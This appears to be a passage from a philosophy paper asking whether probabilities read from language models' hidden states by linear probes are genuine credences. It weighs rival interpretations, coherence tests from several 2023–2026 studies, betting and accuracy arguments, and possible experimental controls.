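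It isn't obvious that this is a rival. Wilder asks whether the beliefs would belong to the underlying model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with a whole preceding conversation. If different instructions produce characters that behave very differently, perhaps the model is a platform on which several agents run, each with its own beliefs. The doctor's credence would then be a real credence, but it would belong to the doctor rather than the model. Or there may be an underlying agent with its own beliefs, in which case it represents the doctor's credences as a novelist represents a character's.

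A feature that switches between characters can be incoherent even when every character is coherent. In Easwaran and Stern's example, you are 40 per cent confident that the rover will launch and 30 per cent confident that it will land, while a friend is coherent too, at 90 and 60 per cent. A feature that matched your credence about the launch and hers about the landing would read 0.4 and 0.6, just like the credences of one person who mistakenly thought the rover more likely to land than to launch. Easwaran and Stern think there is generally no rational pressure for different people's credences to fit together, unless those people share some value and can coordinate their actions to promote it. Incoherence across characters is therefore weak evidence that none of them has credences.

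### The probability of an answer

A feature might also track how likely the model is to give an answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that many directions researchers have labelled "correctness" track this likelihood. They group continuations by answer, much as Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning, and add up the probabilities in each group.

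To separate this quantity from correctness, Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of correct and wrong answers, always using the true labels. They trained some probes on questions where the model strongly favoured the correct answer, and others on questions where it strongly favoured a wrong one. They then tested each probe's answer choices on the same new questions against a baseline that picks the answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. Across four models and three datasets, the first group always beat the baseline and the second always did worse.

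Another probe was trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to rank the more likely one higher. With Qwen2.5-7B, it still picked the correct answer to 78 per cent of the science questions in a standard test set, compared with 50 per cent for the baseline.

These results are good evidence that probes trained on correctness can find something other than correctness, but they are not evidence against credence. If the direction tracks how strongly the model *believes* each answer, training the probe on questions where the model believes a wrong answer would make it favor answers the model disbelieves. The probe would then do badly on new questions, which is the same reversal. Hofweber and colleagues define credence as a share of answer probability, so on their account credence and answer probability may not be distinct.

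A model's credence in an answer should differ from the probability that it gives that answer when the model is lying. A model instructed to give false answers about geography will have a high probability of answering "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France, but presumably it won't believe that Lyon is the capital. The two quantities can also differ in coherence, because answer probabilities can be incoherent across separate questions, as in the museum example.

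### A probability about where the text comes from

The hardest rival to dismiss is the probability of some hidden condition in the process that produces the text. Imagine a machine that is either calm or busy and prints one letter at a time. It prints Q with probability 0.2 when calm and 0.8 when busy, and otherwise prints F. After each letter, it switches condition with probability 0.1. Someone who starts with even odds and sees a Q should raise the probability of "busy" to

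0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8,

and then allow for a possible switch: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The next letter is Q with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

The earlier experiments on such machines used networks trained on the machines' output. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead prompted six ordinary open-source language models with the output of 40 machines. Each prompt was an unexplained string of 20,000 letters. Late in the string, linear probes recovered the correct probabilities of the hidden conditions, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers shuffled the probabilities so that they no longer matched the letters, the fit was extremely poor.

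Balcells and colleagues then edited the hidden states for the last ten letters to match a different set of probabilities. The models' predictions moved towards what those probabilities implied, especially when the edits were in the last third of the layers. Editing in random probabilities did not move the predictions to the same target.

The models may represent only the probabilities of the next letter. In the calm-or-busy machine, anyone who knows that Q has a probability of 0.644 can calculate that "busy" has a probability of 0.74, so no linear probe could distinguish the two. One of the four families of machines has the same property. In two of the others, probes recovered the hidden conditions better from the models' hidden states than a linear formula could from the next-letter probabilities. The editing experiments are less decisive because, as Balcells and colleagues acknowledge,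 the part of the feature that fixes the next-letter probabilities could be producing the effects on the models' predictions. The researchers also chose machines whose output the models could predict well.

Even so, this feature is coherent, changes with the evidence and affects what the model does. It would be strange to accept that networks have credences but deny that this is one. But it is a credence about the machine, just as the 0.8 in the Homer example was a probability about the author.

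### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose a researcher thinks a feature has a 0.2 probability of being the model's credence before testing it for coherence. The table applies Bayes' theorem to this prior, using illustrative figures for how often credences and other features pass the test.

| Chance that a credence passes | Chance that another feature passes | Probability of credence after a pass | After a fail |
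|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

In the bottom row, for example, a pass raises the researcher's probability only slightly, from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.62 ≈ 0.23.

If the Dutch book and accuracy arguments applied to hidden features, incoherence would harm the network, and we might expect training to remove most of it. That would justify a figure like 0.95 for the probability that a credence is coherent. Without the arguments, we have no good reason to expect a network's credences to be much more coherent than a person's, so the figure should be lower. The rival interpretations affect the other figure, the probability that a feature is coherent if it isn't the credence in question. If many features track average opinions, characters or the source of the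 text, coherent features of this kind would not be unusual.

The possibility that other features are coherent weakens a pass as evidence for a credence more than the loss of the Dutch book and accuracy arguments does. Starting from the top row, lowering the pass rate for credences to 0.70 reduces the probability that a passing feature is a credence only from 0.70 to 0.64. Raising the pass rate for other features to 0.60 reduces it to 0.28. The loss of the arguments matters more when a feature fails. In the top row, a fail is almost conclusive evidence that the feature is not a credence. If credences pass only 70 per cent of the time, the probability that a failing feature is a credence is over five times as high.

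Stricter tests can exclude rivals, such as majority belief, that look coherent only when tested on negations. But suppose half of the features that aren't credences track something that really is coherent. No coherence test will exclude those features, however many sentences it covers. Even if every credence passes and every other rival fails, a pass raises the probability that a feature is a credence only from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third.

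### What would distinguish a credence from its rivals?

One difference is that a credence should respond to evidence. Suppose a feature reads 0.4 for "The rover will launch" and 0.3 for "The rover will land", and a researcher adds a reliable report of the launch to the prompt. Standard Bayesian updating would then give a credence of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 in a landing. A feature that tracks the average opinion in the training text should stay near 0.3. A feature that tracks a character's credence should change only if the character hears the news, so the researcher could test for this with a story in which the report arrives while the character is asleep.

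Requiring exactly 0.75 would be too strict. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must cohere over time, since philosophers disagree more about that requirement than about coherence at a single time. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that language models have evidence in the relevant sense, because the models don't perceive anything. But a feature that didn't change at all after a clear report would be a poor candidate for a credence. A feature that did change might still be about the source of the text, since the probabilities that Balcells and colleagues found also change with every letter.

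When a feature agrees with popular opinion, it is harder to tell whether it represents the model's credence or the average opinion. Lewis thought we should attribute to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. A model that learned from text full of a popular myth might reasonably believe the myth, and its credence would then match the average opinion. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a case where the model has information the public lacks.

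A credence should also guide choices on many different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test in which a model is asked which of two similar record players to buy to save money, one at $50 and one at $75. Researchers push the model's hidden state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false. If the model then recommends the $75 one because it is cheaper, that is evidence that it uses the feature as a belief. Although this is only a proposal, it improves on asking the model to label sentences true or false, because a feature that only controlled the answer to "Is 75 bigger than 50?" would not affect the shopping advice.

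A similar experiment could distinguish a credence from an estimate of average opinion. A researcher could have the model advise one contestant on a quiz that rewards correct answers and another on a game that rewards the most popular answers. Editing the feature should mainly change the quiz advice if it is a credence, and the game advice if it is an estimate of average opinion.

Wilder describes a further condition, that an agent's belief should summarise everything it knows about the question. Once we know the belief, learning the truth shouldn't help us predict what the agent will do. Suppose a feature reads 0.6 for each of 100 patients, 60 of whom are ill, and the model faces the same stakes in every case. If it recommends treatment for 55 of the 60 ill patients but only 10 of the 40 healthy ones, it must be using information that the feature leaves out, so the feature is at most part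 of the model's credence.

Interventions can also show that a feature has the wrong effects. Yu and colleagues built a steering vector by subtracting hidden states for wrong answers from those for correct ones, and added it to the hidden states of Gemma-3-4B. The vector strengthened the model's preference for whichever answer was already likelier, even when that answer was wrong, so it didn't make the model more correct.

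An edit to a credence should spread to the propositions that depend on it. If researchers push the feature's reading for "The rover launched" towards false in the middle of a passage, later readings for "The rover landed" should fall too, and the model should become less likely to recommend booking a hotel for the landing celebrations. A feature that represents average opinion might show the first effect, since people's opinions about the two propositions are related, but it is much less likely to show both.

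### Can bets define a credence?

How much weight each of these tests should carry depends on what a credence is. On the simplest account, it is a betting rate. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, explain that a bet on A with price C and prize S is fair for an agent who is willing both to buy it and to sell it. If C/S is the same for every fair bet on A, that ratio is the agent's betting rate and, on this account, the agent's degree of belief in A.

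If credences are betting rates, a feature that nobody bets on can't be a credence, however coherent it is. It could at most cause the model's betting rates. Researchers would have to look for credences in the model's choices, and a probe would be useful only for explaining those choices. This account fixes the numerical scale of credences. It also allows them to be incoherent, because someone can have a betting rate of 0.6 on rain and 0.6 on no rain.

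An offer to bet can change what the agent believes. If a stranger at a racetrack offers you a bet on the favourite at your own odds, you may suspect that he knows something about the horse. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* distinguishes an agent's credence in A from her credence, supposing she gets the chance to bet on A, that A would be true if she did. A similar problem arose with the small models whose stated probabilities changed when they saw the payoffs.

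Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reject de Finetti's reduction of credences to betting behaviour, as well as accounts on which bets merely measure credences or on which preferences in general define them. One of their examples is a Zen monk who, like Christensen's imagined agents, has degrees of belief but no preferences. They conclude that we should take "degree of belief" as a basic concept, which we understand through the theory of rational belief and decision rather than through a definition. Other philosophers still defend accounts based on preferences, and the monk is a counterexample only if he could have credences without preferences.

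If Eriksson and Hájek are right, the fact that a feature places no bets doesn't prevent it from being a credence. But then no single test would settle whether it is one, so researchers would have to rely on several kinds of imperfect evidence.

Wilder discusses a different account, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, on which something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a fairly rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its information and purposes. Beliefs then belong to the whole model, and no single feature has to correspond to them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. Even if researchers found no such representations, a follower of Dennett could still say that the model had credences.

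Easwaran and Stern point out that the two classic arguments also rest on different and perhaps incompatible ideas of what a credence is. A credence guides action in the Dutch book argument and aims at the truth in the accuracy argument. The two roles usually go together in people, but they might not in a network. One feature could set the betting prices a model offers but track what its user wants to hear, while another could track the truth closely even though later layers don't use it. Both might be coherent, and which one we should call a credence would depend on which role we cared about.

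## How coherent are the probabilities that probes read from hidden states?

The simplest coherence test for a probe is to add "not" to a sentence and see whether the probe's answer flips. Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test in 2023 on LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. They trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as cities, animals and inventions, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and five of the six probes scored below that.

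A score below chance suggests that the probes ignore the word "not". A probe that is right about 90 per cent of plain statements and ignores "not" will be right about only 10 per cent of their negations. It might give both a true statement and its negation a probability of 0.95, and these sum to 1.9 instead of 1. Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, along with the plain version of every science statement in the test. The probes still did poorly on the negated science statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

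Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, Burns and colleagues' method of training a probe so that its readings for a statement and its negation sum to 1. Linear probes reached a loss between 0.002 and 0.004, so the sums typically missed 1 by no more than about 0.06. But the probes classified only 53 to 56 per cent of the statements correctly (the lowest possible score was 50), so their nearly coherent readings were almost useless for identifying which statements were true.

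### A test with conditional statements

Dies and colleagues ran a much larger test on 12 fine-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements are about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. About half contain "not", so the probes' training data includes negation. Some are about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and are labeled "neither".

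The researchers trained a probe on about 55 per cent of the statements in each domain. They used another 20 per cent to convert its raw scores into shares for "true", "false" and "neither", and tested it on the rest. They chose the best layer for each model and domain, which was often near the middle of the network. Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers, which may partly explain their poor results.

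Dies and colleagues tested how the readings fit together by pairing a statement P that the probe classed as true with another statement x that it didn't class as false. They then read the hidden states for "Given x, P" with a separate probe, trained on 6,750 conditionals of this form. The training labels followed a rule from three-valued logic, in which the conditional has the same label as P unless x is false, in which case it is labeled "neither".

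Write T, F and N for the three shares, and C for the conditional "Given x, P". The labelling rule then limits which shares can go together:

- T(C) ≤ T(P), because the conditional is true only when P is true.
- F(C) ≤ F(P), because the conditional is false only when P is false.
- F(x) ≤ N(C), because the conditional is neither whenever x is false.
- N(C) ≤ N(P) + F(x), because the conditional is neither only when P is neither or x is false.

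Dies and colleagues prove that these four inequalities are also sufficient. If they hold, some assignment of weights to the nine combinations of truth values for x and P reproduces all the shares.

T(C) differs from the ordinary conditional credence in P given x. For the feature that read 0.4 for the rover's launch and 0.3 for its landing, the conditional credence was 0.75. The coherent shares for "Given that the rover launches, it lands" are 0.3 for true, 0.1 for false and 0.6 for neither. Dividing 0.3 by the combined share for true and false would give 0.75, but Dies and colleagues deliberately leave out this division so that a shift towards "neither" counts against P. A side effect is that a feature would fail their test if it read 0.75 for the conditional, which is the credence a good Bayesian would have.

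### Measuring the distance for one pair

Suppose P is "Surat is in India", x is "Oslo is in Norway", and the probes give the readings on the left of each arrow.

| | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.08 → 0.05 |
| x | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.06 → 0.06 |
| Given x, P | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.14 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |

The readings break one inequality because the conditional's false share is 0.14, which exceeds P's false share of 0.02 by 0.12. The numbers to the right of the arrows are the nearest coherent readings, measured by total squared change. Both false shares move to 0.08, and the other shares in those two rows adjust so that each row still sums to 1.

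The squared changes add up to 0.0108. Dies and colleagues divide this sum by nine, the number of readings, and take the square root:

√(0.0108 / 9) = 0.035.

This distance is much smaller than the excess of 0.12 because it averages over all nine readings, including the three that don't move. Even if the probes gave P and x a probability of 1 and the conditional a probability of 0, the distance would be at most a third, so 0.06 is larger than it sounds.

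### Results

Dies and colleagues tested almost 30 million pairs. No model was exactly coherent on more than 0.206 per cent of the pairs in any domain. They calculated each model's median distance from coherence, and the median of these across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for word meanings. They describe the adjustments needed to reach coherence as modest.

The probabilities look less coherent when the individual violations are measured. Depending on the model and domain, the conditional's "neither" share was too high in 68 to 97 per cent of pairs, by an average of 0.05 to 0.32 in those pairs. Its "false" share was too high in 45 to 94 per cent of pairs. Dies and colleagues point out that these limits are often very tight. Since the probe classes P as true, P usually has little probability left for "false" and "neither", so even a small amount of doubt about the conditional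 breaks an inequality.

The distance from coherence also depends on the probe. A support vector machine gave results similar to the main probe's. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between each class's average hidden state and the average for the rest, gave readings further from coherence, especially for cities and word meanings. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the simpler probe not being designed for probabilities over three classes. That explanation is sensible, but it means the distance reflects both the network and the probe, so a researcher who used only the simpler probe would have reported a less coherent network.

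The test also cannot detect some kinds of incoherence. It checks each pair separately, so the readings for all the statements together might not fit any single set of weights. For example, readings of 0.5 for each of three horses pass for any two of them, but if only one horse can win, the three readings sum to 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1. The inequalities also don't compare a statement with its negation. A probe could read 0.9 for "Surat is in India", 0.9 for "Surat is not in India" and 0.9 for the conditional that joins them, with the remainder split evenly, and still pass.

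When Dies and colleagues used conjunctions instead of conditionals, their probes gave different estimates for "x and P" and "P and x", although the two sentences have the same content. Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as evidence against treating the estimates as a measure of belief. But Dies and colleagues trained a separate probe for each order, so some of the difference may come from the probes.

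### Do the readings predict what the model does?

Dies and colleagues mainly studied how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. They define the stability of P as the fraction of statements x for which T(C) stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest true share of any statement that the probe classes as true, usually between 0.4 and 0.55. For example, if T(C) stays above the threshold for 880 of 1,000 statements, P has a stability of 0.88. Average stability was typically 0.88 for statements about cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for drugs.

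They then checked whether stability predicts how a model responds to pressure. They matched statements that had almost the same true share but different stability, and asked the model whether each was true or false. A simulated user challenged each answer three times, with replies such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" The researchers recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer moved in either direction after each challenge.

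The less stable statements moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The effects were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for word meanings. The 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one, and included zero in the other 24. The agreement in direction is suggestive, but most of the individual results are weak. The effects were smaller and less consistent in the pre-trained versions of the same models, perhaps because they had not learned to hold a conversation.

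The experiment found that the readings correlate with the model's behaviour. Calculating coherence could not have shown this, because a set of readings can be perfectly coherent and still be unrelated to what the model says next. But the correlation doesn't establish that the model uses whatever the probe reads, since obscure facts might have both lower stability and less reliable answers either way.

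Stability and coherence are also more closely related than they look. In coherent readings, T(C) can fall below T(P) by at most F(x), because P can be true without the conditional being true only when x is false. If P has a true share of 0.95 and x has a false share of 0.05, T(C) must be at least 0.90. A T(C) below the threshold would therefore be badly incoherent, as well as counting against P's stability. The statements x often have small false shares, so much of the instability in firmly held beliefs is probably incoherence. If so, the experiment suggests that incoherent readings are associated with less settled answers.

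To show that a model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the hidden states. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) did this with models that predicted the output of machines with hidden conditions, like the calm-or-busy machine. In some early layers, a linear probe could recover the correct probabilities of the conditions well, but replacing the entire hidden state at those layers did not change the model's predictions as expected. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, such interventions failed completely. A probe's readings can therefore match an ideal set of credences, and so be coherent, at a layer where changing the hidden state doesn't change the predictions as it should.

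### A test of all four requirements

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) set out to test language models for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, the requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. They trained linear probes on whole hidden states and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens.

Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and with probes tested on datasets they weren't trained on. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. They argue that the evidence supports attributing beliefs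 to the models on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

This is broader evidence than a coherence score alone, because we would have no particular reason to expect a feature that merely happened to add up like a probability to change the model's behaviour. Coherence was moderate, while the model's use of the states was reliable. If credences can be incoherent, this is the combination an imperfect believer would show. On Davidson's view, whether the states count as beliefs at all depends on whether moderate coherence is enough.

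"Moderate" and "modest adjustments" are also hard to compare, because nobody has established how far from coherence a genuine credence would be or how close to it an unrelated feature could come.

### How much of the coherence comes from the probe?

Some of the coherence is guaranteed by the calibration step that Dies and colleagues use, which makes each sentence's three probabilities sum to 1 whatever the hidden states are like. The step doesn't make the probabilities for different sentences consistent with each other.

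A probe that learns to reproduce its training labels will also tend to give coherent readings, because the labels are themselves coherent. True statements have false negations, and Dies and colleagues labelled every conditional by the same rule from which the inequalities follow.

The correct labels for P, x and the conditional always form a coherent set, so the nearest coherent set can't be further from the probe's readings than the labels are. The distance from coherence therefore can't exceed the probe's root-mean-square error. Suppose all three sentences are true and a probe gives each of them 0.98 for "true" and 0.01 for each alternative. Its root-mean-square error is 0.014, so its distance from coherence is at most 0.014. That is below the median of 0.015 for cities, the best result in the study. A probe this accurate about where cities are would match that result whether or not the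 network keeps its own estimates coherent.

The choice of pairs also makes the test easier. The probe doesn't class any of the statements x as false, so if it is right about x, the correct label for the conditional is the label for P. A probe could therefore give the same reading for the conditional as for P, regardless of x. In the worked example, the conditional shares would then be 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, which are exactly coherent with the rest. However, x was false in a third of the training examples, so training favored probes that used x. The probes were also almost never exactly coherent, which shows that they weren't simply repeating their readings for P.

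Some methods train the probe to be coherent. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* proposes running several probes at once, on the hypothesis that a model's beliefs arise from many internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. Training minimises the incoherence of all their readings, plus a penalty for indecision. If the remaining incoherence is large, the model may have no beliefs about those claims, or the probes may have missed the right rules of thumb, so this result is of some interest. Low incoherence is partly a result of the training and can mean little, as shown by the near-coherent probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained without labels.

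### What would a control look like?

The most useful control would apply the same measure to a quantity that isn't the model's credence. For example, researchers could put a fictional atlas in the prompt, in which Surat is in Peru, and train a probe on what is true in the atlas, keeping the kind of probe, the calibration and the four inequalities the same. If the distance were again 0.015, the original result would be no reason to prefer the credence interpretation. This outcome seems likely, because truth in a consistent fiction obeys the same rules as actual truth.

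Dies and colleagues have no such control and don't report a chance level for the distance, although they could calculate one by shuffling conditional readings between pairs. If most readings for cities are close to certainty, the shuffled readings might be almost as coherent as the originals. They did use a similar shuffle elsewhere, to show that the same beliefs tend to be unusually stable in different models.

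Mendozza and Søgaard describe their probes as controlled. A common control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels to see how much it can learn on its own. This guards against a probe that learns the task itself, but not against one that reads a feature tracking average opinion or a character's beliefs. Mendozza and Søgaard also test their probes across datasets. A probe can't have learned the answers for a dataset it never saw, so any coherence it shows there depends less on its training labels.

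Researchers could extend this work by training a probe only on plain statements and testing it on negations, conjunctions and conditionals, so that the training labels include none of the logical relations being tested. Levinstein and Herrmann's original experiment used this design and is harder to pass than the later experiments.

The experiments with hidden machines show that researchers can control for a rival quantity. For each of their 40 machines, Balcells and colleagues could calculate in advance how much better a probe should recover the hidden conditions from the network than from the next-letter probabilities alone. The observed differences matched these predictions, including where the theory predicted no difference. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a good fit alone. The test was possible because the researchers had written down both quantities exactly, which nobody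 can yet do for a model's credences about cities.

### Prices and accuracy scores for the same readings

The Dutch book and accuracy-dominance arguments both apply to the readings in the worked example if somebody uses those readings. If a firm sets prices from the probe, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on "the conditional is false" for 14 cents and buy from it a ticket on "P is false" for 2 cents, where each winning ticket pays a dollar. Whenever the conditional is false, P is also false, so the bookmaker's ticket pays whenever the firm's does. The firm therefore loses at least 12 cents to the bookmaker in every case.

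Someone who relies on the readings for information would also get more accurate information from the coherent ones. The distance that Dies and colleagues use is closely related to the Brier score, so the theorem about the nearest coherent credences carries over. Moving all nine readings to the nearest coherent set improves their total Brier score by at least nine times the squared distance, whichever of the nine combinations of truth values is actual. The guaranteed improvement is 0.0108 in the worked example and, at the median distances, about 0.002 for cities and 0.035 for word meanings.

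These are reasons for the firm or the reader to correct the numbers. In the study by Dies and colleagues, the models answered questions and faced challenges, but they never set a price or placed a bet. The loss that trained the probe rewarded accuracy, but it changed only the probe's weights, so it can't make accuracy the standard for anything in the network. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results come closer to making the arguments apply, because they suggest that the directions affect what a model does. They still don't show that the model uses positions along those directions as probabilities when it chooses, or that an inaccurate position is a fault in the network.

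Dies and colleagues call their readings estimates of support based on the model's representations, and don't claim to observe a unique set of credences. They already record the probability that a model answers "true" or "false". If they also asked the model about each conditional, they could check whether its answers violate the same inequalities as the probe's readings, in the same cases. If they did, the incoherence would be unlikely to come from the probe alone.
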